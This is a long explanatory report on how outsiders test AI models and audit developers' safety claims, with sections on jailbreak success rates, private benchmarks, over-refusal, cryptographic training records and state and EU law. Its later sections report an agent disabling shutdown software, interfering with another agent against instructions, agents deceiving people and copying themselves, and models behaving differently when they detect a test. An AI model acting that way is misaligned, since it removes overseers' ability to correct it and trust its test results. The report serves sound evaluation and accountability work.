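An outsider with access to a model can try to reproduce its developer's published test results, or test the model even if the developer has published nothing about safety. A simple list of harmful questions may not reveal much, because the developer may have trained the model on those questions or very similar ones. Testers learn more by adding a comparison that the developer couldn't easily prepare for.

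### The model before and after tuning

Developers of open-weight models often release both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a tuned version, which has also been trained to be a usable assistant. If a tester sends both the same harmful requests, the difference in their answers shows the combined effect of everything the developer did after pretraining.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares versions of a small Mistral model on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The base model scored 0.92 for harmfulness, and Mistral's tuned version scored 0.06. Training the base model on LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen answers, lowered its score only to 0.68. Teaching a model to answer questions well evidently doesn't do much to make it refuse, so Mistral's tuning probably included something aimed at reducing harm. A developer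 that publishes as little about safety as Mistral may still have done some safety training.

The figures for one of Alibaba's Qwen models were very different. Its base version scored about 0.29 before any tuning, perhaps because the pretraining text included refusals written by other models. A tester who looked only at the tuned version might credit Alibaba's safety training with refusals that the base model already produced. Base models also tend to continue a request instead of answering it, so a low score can be partly due to useless answers.

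An outsider could check some of developers' claims about training by comparing the base and tuned versions of a model. Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek says it uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values. The comparison would show whether the model's answers changed in that direction, although it wouldn't reveal the data. If xAI released its base models, outsiders could also easily check its claim that its models naturally tend to refuse malicious requests.

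A large difference between the versions can still be fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) examined where in an answer the two versions diverge. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. At each position, the researchers compared the two sets of probabilities using a standard measure called KL divergence:

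divergence = sum over all tokens of P_tuned × ln(P_tuned / P_base)

Suppose an answer can start only with a refusal or with help. If the tuned model gives the refusal a 90% chance and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. If both models give it the same chance, the divergence is zero. The researchers found that most of the divergence came in the first few tokens. Making an untuned model more likely to begin with a refusal was enough to make it about as safe as a tuned one.

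A model like this can do well in tests before release and fail as soon as something gets it past the opening words of a response. This can happen even if its developer completed harmlessness training and published accurate results. The findings are about models from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have trained refusals more deeply since then.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Suppose that models A and B each refuse 95% of the harmful requests in a public benchmark. A tester writes 200 new requests of the same kinds, keeps them private, and finds that A refuses 90% of them and B refuses 45%. People who misuse a model don't restrict themselves to a benchmark's wording, so the new requests give a better idea of the risk.

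Some of the change could be due to chance. If the benchmark also has 200 requests, and p is the share of new requests that a model refuses, the margin of error for the drop is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + p × (1 − p) / 200)

This is about 5 points for A and 8 points for B. A's 5-point drop might therefore be luck, but B's 50-point drop can't plausibly be. The new requests also can't be much harder in general, because A handled them almost as well as the old ones.

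The test shows that the 95% was misleading, but it doesn't show why. B's developer may have trained on the benchmark deliberately to get a good score, or by accident, if the questions were on web pages it collected for pretraining. It may also have made an honest effort but used too narrow a range of harmful prompts.

Testers can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time. If B refuses a request but answers a paraphrase of it, the model is probably responding to the wording. Translating the request shows whether the refusal carries over to other languages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.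 An English-only test would have missed most of this effect, although CAISI was testing for censorship and didn't report any tests with harmful requests.

Testing a model over a longer conversation can expose failures that single questions don't. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic recommended testing whole conversations, Business Standard reports. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

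This standard is much stricter than it may seem. If a model has a 2% chance of giving an inappropriate answer at each turn, and the turns are independent, it has about a 33% chance of giving at least one in 20 turns.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested only the model's abilities, but it shows how much difference unfamiliar questions can make. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI (2026) included private tests and judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 74% on a public test of fixing software, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The scores on CAISI's private programming test were 44% and 60%. The private test measures a somewhat different skill, translating programs from one language to another, so familiarity may explain only part of the larger gap. CAISI chose its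 tests before it knew the results, so it is less likely to have picked ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a more formal version of such checks. Its Safety Washing Index gives auditors a rubric with several criteria and four formal design requirements. The paper describes five ways evaluations can overestimate safety and cites published results as evidence of each. It also distinguishes "structural decoupling", where test scores don't track real behaviour, from ordinary distribution shift, where any model may do worse on material unlike its training data.

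Testers can draw a similar distinction by including ordinary questions in each unfamiliar set. If B refuses fewer harmful requests in Swahili but also does much worse at arithmetic in Swahili, it may understand the language poorly. If its arithmetic is no worse, its safety training probably didn't carry over. An auditor should report such results separately, because two models could get the same overall index score for very different reasons.

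### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Testers can prevent this by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a hospital can protect itself from a cyberattack. A simple measure of how well the model tells them apart is:

discrimination = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

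The table continues the earlier example and adds model C, which refuses almost anything that sounds dangerous. The figures are invented.

| Model | Benchmark requests refused | New harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Discrimination on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 8% | 82 points |
| B | 95% | 45% | 3% | 42 points |
| C | 99% | 99% | 60% | 39 points |

C would rank first on the benchmark alone, though its developer may have only rewarded refusals whenever a prompt contained certain words. But discrimination treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it is also an incomplete measure of safety. A tester worried about biological weapons may reasonably prefer C to B.

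Refusing is sometimes the wrong response. Anthropic's November advice gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It does well on a test of refusals, but a person with suicidal thoughts may need empathy and help finding human support. Anthropic recommends that psychologists and other specialists help decide what a good answer would be. Anthropic sells models that compete with the ones outsiders are testing, so it has an interest in which tests become standard, but measuring both harmful answers and mistaken refusals is still sound advice.

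Grading the answers is another problem. Testers often use AI models as judges because there are too many answers for people to read. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI safety judges' verdicts depend more on stylistic markers, such as whether the answer contains a refusal, than on its substance. An AI judge might therefore pass an answer that apologises and adds a warning but then gives dangerous instructions. According to Business Standard, Anthropic raises the same problem and notes that AI judges may favour longer answers and models from their own developer.

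### Safety scores that follow capability

Some benchmarks described as safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested for this by comparing dozens of models' scores on capability and safety benchmarks.

They began with 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This single number, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is:

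ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

For instance, if five models are in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. If the order is reversed, the correlation is −100%.

Correlations between pairs of capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capabilities may be little more than another capability test. Ren and colleagues considered a correlation below 40% low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

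| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Hold conversations that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse despite attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
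| Sycophancy | Resist repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no new safety work, and truthfully report that its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA had gone up. The larger model would probably also be more sycophantic and answer more questions about biological weapons correctly, and the developer might not report either change.

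The choice of formula can have the same effect as the choice of benchmark. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also depends on accuracy. In its simplest form, it gives the first model 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and Brier scores on one test, but only 20.1% when they measured calibration error alone.

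Leading laboratories can be misled too. The bias test BBQ has one set of questions in which the facts are unclear and another in which they are clear. The second set is mainly for comparison, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results from this second set as a measure of safety.

The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so the study's correlation wouldn't show that capability caused the higher score. The results for base models partly answer this objection, because TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among these models, which haven't had any safety tuning. A model with fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect, whatever the reason, and a developer is entitled to report the improvement, but it isn't evidence that a safety technique worked.

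Outsiders can allow for capability by comparing a model with others of similar ability. If a developer's safety score rises from 70 to 78 but equally capable models average 79, the improvement is about what greater capability alone would predict. A large improvement on jailbreak tests would be better evidence of specific safety work, because more capable models in the study did no better on those tests than less capable ones.

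The correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change. Some of the researchers also help create benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks, the adviser to xAI, worked on this study and on WMDP, which came out well, but he also helped create ETHICS, which came out badly.

### DeepSeek and its "risk control system"

Outside testers have consistently found that the refusals of DeepSeek's models are easy to get past. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 soon after its release, and all 50 worked. If such prompts normally worked 90% of the time, 50 successes in a row would happen about once in 200 attempts, so R1's true failure rate on prompts like these was probably above 90%. Cisco sells security products and benefits when customers worry about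 attacks on AI.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1), and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three but responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

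These results are broadly consistent with the high jailbreaking rate that DeepSeek itself reported. They raise more doubts about its claim that a "risk control system" has resolved the problem.

A risk control system operates outside the model, for instance by checking its inputs and outputs. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* points out that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers instead of using the company's service. The test therefore couldn't show whether the system works, but it does show what happens when a business runs the downloaded model without similar protection. To measure the system's effect, a tester could send the same requests to the downloaded model and to DeepSeek's own service, and compare the answers.

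The nearest thing to a test of DeepSeek's service is *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which used DeepSeek's official interface for software developers to test V4 Pro. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but each of three methods of getting past its refusals worked at least 98% of the time in every category. The model remained nearly as capable at biology, chemistry and coding under these methods.

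Nothing in the developer interface stopped these attacks in May 2026. This doesn't disprove DeepSeek's claim, which was about R1, and the company may apply its system only in its chatbot. V4 Pro scored 100% on direct requests, which illustrates why they are a poor test.

One of the three attacks was already public and had worked on an earlier model, V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek may not have tried it before the release, may have tried and failed to fix the weakness, or may have decided that the weakness was acceptable. Only the first would mean that DeepSeek hadn't run the test, but all three leave a known problem in the released model. FAR.AI, which employs the researchers, specialises in finding such weaknesses and attracts attention when it does. Its report shows that V4 Pro's safeguards are weak, but it gives no comparable figures for American models, so readers can't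 tell from it how unusual that is.

### Better results from Z.ai and Alibaba

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better in CAISI's tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also graded how much relevant detail each answer contained, and found that the best jailbreak tended to make answers less detailed. None of 31 public methods of hijacking an agent worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed automatically, though not as long as the closed American models.

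GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws, perhaps because none of the tasks sounded openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, and its report on GLM-5 describes no data about harm. Someone who read only the company's documents would have expected a model that rarely refused. Z.ai may have done safety training that it didn't describe, or GLM-5.2 may have learned to refuse from text that other companies' models wrote.

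CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and ran GLM-5.2 without any. This setup matches how people would use each model if they hosted GLM-5.2 themselves, but it makes the comparison a poor measure of how well the developers trained their models. Z.ai's own service might block more. On the other hand, CAISI didn't try removing GLM-5.2's refusals by changing its parameters, which anyone who downloads the model can do.

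Alibaba has also done better in tests than its documents would suggest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and ranked Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking among the three safest, alongside two open-weight models from OpenAI. Huawei competes with Alibaba in AI, so it has little commercial reason to flatter it, although both benefit if Chinese models have a good reputation. Alibaba and Z.ai beat Meta in the part of the Future of Life Institute's index that includes benchmark performance.

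Huawei's researchers also warn that training a model further, or training it on another model's output, may systematically weaken its safety. This matters for fast followers, which often release many small models made this way.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that safeguards and capability need separate tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It got through 17 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows which models are better at hacking, not which would refuse more often. The network had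 no defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one.

### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI companies to stay ahead. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST announced the 2025 results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Such an agency is likely to choose comparisons that make Chinese models look bad, or to publicise results that do.

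The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's finding that Chinese models are falling further behind with an independent index that shows the gap staying about the same. That disagreement is about capability, but the same incentives apply to safety. Politics can also delay results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

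CAISI has also published findings that don't suit its government. It reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. These findings are more persuasive because CAISI had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Its criticisms of DeepSeek are easier to believe because Cisco and FAR.AI found the same weakness, and DeepSeek itself reported a similar one. The results on private tests are harder to check because outsiders can't see the questions to rerun them.

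### Shutting down DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves when it has a task to finish. In one test, Fangcun warned the agent that it was about to be shut down, and the agent disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. When Fangcun also explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%, The Straits Times reports.

The gap between the two figures suggests that the model has no strong tendency to avoid shutdown in all circumstances, because a single instruction probably wouldn't have had such a large effect if it had one. Fangcun's researchers thought that its drive to finish a job could override caution. A business could reduce the risk by adding the instruction to every task, but many won't know they need it, and 2% is still a lot for an agent that runs thousands of times a day. In another test, the model stopped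 a second agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. DeepSeek may have worked on those problems, or the newer model may be better at following instructions in general. A tester could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the model improved as much at following instructions unrelated to safety.

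Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, says it worked independently of DeepSeek. As a third-party safety organisation, it benefits if people think outside testing is necessary. But a Chinese group has little to gain politically from criticising one of China's best-known AI companies, which makes its criticisms somewhat more credible.

A model's failure in a safety test doesn't show that its developer is careless unless careful developers' models do better in the same test. *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters review of more than 200 documents carried by the Straits Times, found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their permissions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, said these were "the same warning signs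 US labs are seeing", in less capable systems. Many of the experiments were also designed to provoke failures.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the work behind it

A model's answers don't show which technique produced them. In the Mistral experiment, the researchers also tried Urial, which puts instructions and example answers in the prompt without training the model. It lowered the base model's harmfulness score from 0.92 to 0.10, almost as far as Mistral's tuning did. An outsider who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the developer had used RLHF, constitutional training or a well-written prompt. Filters, and refusals learned from another company's model, can also make answers less harmful.

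A model's answers also don't show whether the developer tested it. A tester who found that Grok Code Fast 1 was often dishonest might have concluded that xAI had never checked, although xAI had measured its dishonesty rate. A developer that did no testing could also release a well-behaved model, particularly if it had copied a careful company's training data. Finding out whether a developer ran tests requires evidence from inside the company, which outsiders can't get through the public interface.

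Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to detect evaluations, so its results may not fully reflect normal use. Leading laboratories face this problem too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's results and noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's tests had missed.

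A model can behave worse when it recognises a test. Anthropic recreated the conditions of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and tested two other models in the simulation. These two took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better in a real network, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation and acted the same way. Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

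## What would make the claims verifiable and false claims costly?

An outsider can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether its developer did. Someone independent has to see the company's records to find out. Developers also need a reason not to lie. Several American states and the European Union have recently passed laws that provide one, but those laws have large gaps.

### What each kind of access can confirm

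*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers, as any customer can. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine and alter the model's parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

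Black-box access lets an auditor confirm how a model behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. An auditor who read only documents could approve a model with excellent records even if it would help any user build a bomb. But a black-box auditor can't study a model separately from the filters around it. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

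White-box access makes it much easier to find hidden failures. An auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer, or train the model on a few harmful examples to find out what it can do once it stops refusing. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. DeepSeek and Z.ai release such models, which gives the public access that Anthropic and OpenAI don't give for their flagship models.

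Even so, the parameters can't show whether a developer adopted a technique in name only, because they contain no dates and no list of the prompts used in training. An auditor needs the preference data and the labellers' instructions to learn whether labellers judged answers for harm. The auditor also needs dated logs and a record of who approved a release to learn whether tests came before it. These records are more useful for this purpose than the parameters, which companies guard much more closely.

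Staff can reveal what documents omit, such as whether anyone read a test report before the launch, but their legal protection is uneven. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late changes narrowed who qualifies. Excluding contractors matters for claims about RLHF because they often do the labelling, as they did for InstructGPT, and know whether anyone asked them to judge harm.

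### Which audit could settle the question

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. The table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026 and applies its descriptions of the levels to a developer's claims that it trained on preference data about harm and that it tested the model before release.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Could it confirm the two claims? | Expected readiness |
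|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | No, the auditor mostly takes the company's word about training | Available |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Yes, from samples, if the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Yes, and it would catch most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, even if the company tried hard to deceive | Possibly late 2027 |

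Level 2 is the lowest level that would be enough. At this level, auditors see samples of the training and testing logs, parts of the training data and the records of release decisions. They also rerun some of the company's tests. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor concludes that it reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed". Such an audit could have settled the open questions about xAI's releases of Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1.

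An accurate audit can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved model and readers assume the others are similar. This is a particular risk with fast followers that release a model in many sizes. The audited version may also differ from the one customers use, so a level 2 auditor would compare statistical patterns in the outputs of both.

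Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and they assume significant investment in their dates for the top two levels. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, so the proposed scale of auditing should be treated with some caution. This doesn't affect the point about which records can be used to answer which question.

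Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises, or send their programs to the company's computers without receiving a copy of the model's parameters. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

### Committing to a training record

At level 2, a dishonest company could still rewrite its logs before the auditor arrived. Cryptography can prevent this. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. A developer could use fingerprints to commit to a training record as follows:

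1. It divides the training run into segments. For each one, it saves the data, the settings and the model's parameters at the start and end.
2. It computes a fingerprint for each segment, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until only one is left.
3. It publishes that final fingerprint before releasing the model. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data.
4. An auditor later picks segments at random. The developer hands them over with the intermediate fingerprints that link them to the published one. For a million segments, each link takes only about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is about a million.
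5. The auditor repeats the training for those segments and checks that it produces the recorded parameters, allowing for small rounding differences.

The first four steps prove that the record hasn't changed since the developer published the fingerprint. They don't prove that the record was true, since a developer can commit to an invented one. The fifth step ties the record to real training. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them, then:

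P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run of 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 would take 0.6% of the original computation. Random checks would probably miss a lie confined to a few segments.

An auditor could use the opened segments to check whether the preference data included comparisons about harm and whether the training gave them any weight. Anthropic's early RLHF work calls this weight λ, and the settings in a developer's own record would show if it had set λ to zero.

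The same technique can show that tests came before a release. Before the launch, the developer publishes one fingerprint of its test results and another of the model's parameters. With an open-weight model, anyone can compute the fingerprint of the downloaded file and check whether it is the model the developer tested. A developer could cheat by committing to ten sets of results and revealing only the best. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep a single log that it could add to but not edit.

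Computing fingerprints costs very little, but storing the parameters at every step and making the training repeatable are expensive. Brundage and colleagues include "proof of training" among the records a level 3 auditor would see, so they don't expect it to become routine before 2027.

### Testing inside attested hardware

An auditor running private tests doesn't want the developer to see the questions, while the developer doesn't want the auditor to copy the model. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can address both concerns with a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

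The two sides first agree on a testing program and compute its fingerprint. The chip loads the program and produces a statement of what it has loaded, signed with a key the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this attestation. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The program runs the test and releases only the score and the fingerprints of the model and the questions.

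Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tested mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using H100 enclaves. These trials involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use. They place attested hardware at level 4 of their scheme, a level they consider infeasible today. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors destroy some of the chips to look for tampering.

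Neither technique can prove that the safety work was any good. Suppose a developer commits to a genuine record containing 50 comparisons about harm, all about rude jokes. It then runs an attested test of 20 questions that its model was certain to refuse. Every fingerprint and signature would be correct, and they would prove that the developer ran the procedures it described. An expert would still have to read the data and the questions to judge whether they could achieve their purpose.

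### Disclosure and audit law in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws impose the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out SB 53's main requirements. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

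*California § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) imposes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only on large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. If a regulator catches one false claim in ten and fines the developer $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000 per false claim, which deters only false claims worth less than about that much to the developer.

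Large developers can also be fined for failing to comply with their own frameworks, so specific promises are legally riskier than vague ones. The attorney general can enforce a numerical limit on dishonesty, but can do very little with a promise to release a model only if the company judges its risks acceptable. In June 2026, xAI moved from the first kind of framework to the second, which reduced its legal exposure, whatever its reason for the change.

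The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers transparency, incident reporting and violations, and lets the state make further rules. Like California, New York cut its penalties before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both maximum fines fell by nine-tenths: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

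The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework. By contrast, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Fines are the same as in New York. The law's ban on misleading statements starts earlier, in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

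These audits could confirm that tests preceded a release, if the company's framework requires this. They probably won't confirm most claims about RLHF or constitutional training. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as checking whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor would have reason to examine the preference data only if the company had listed harmlessness training among its protections against catastrophic risks.

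California's law is the only one of the three state laws already in force, and the state's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case over a safety claim. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he also predicted that audits, which were in his earlier bill but not in SB 53, could return. Trump's December 2025 executive order discourages states from regulating AI, so all three laws may face a federal challenge.

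The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while officials verify the companies' claims. California currently relies more on trust than on verification, and the report concludes that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

### European powers and American consumer law

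The EU's AI Act gives regulators much more power to investigate directly. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

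A developer that supplies misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which could deter a false claim even if a $1 million fine would not.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive commercial claims, which covers companies and models of any size. Its case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, is a close precedent for claims about safety training. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants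 of them.

In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Both companies agreed to orders that barred them from making such claims without evidence. Neither paid a fine at that stage, though breaking an FTC order can lead to one.

Neither case involved a language model's refusals or dangerous capabilities. But the claim about millions of faces was about training data, and the FTC treated it as something a company must be able to support. A developer that advertised "100,000 human comparisons about harm" but had collected only 500 would be in a similar position.

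### What falls through the gaps

**Developers below the thresholds.** A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the three state laws wouldn't have applied to V3 even if DeepSeek had been a Californian company. Newer models may be closer to the threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise argues that small entities can build models as capable and potentially as risky as those of large developers.

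New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a foreign developer isn't automatically exempt. But a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that recalling an open-weight model wouldn't reach copies already downloaded.

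Customers may have more influence here than regulators. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit when they buy AI systems, and a bank or hospital could require one before running a downloaded model. A developer that wanted those customers would then have to open its records to auditors, wherever it was based.

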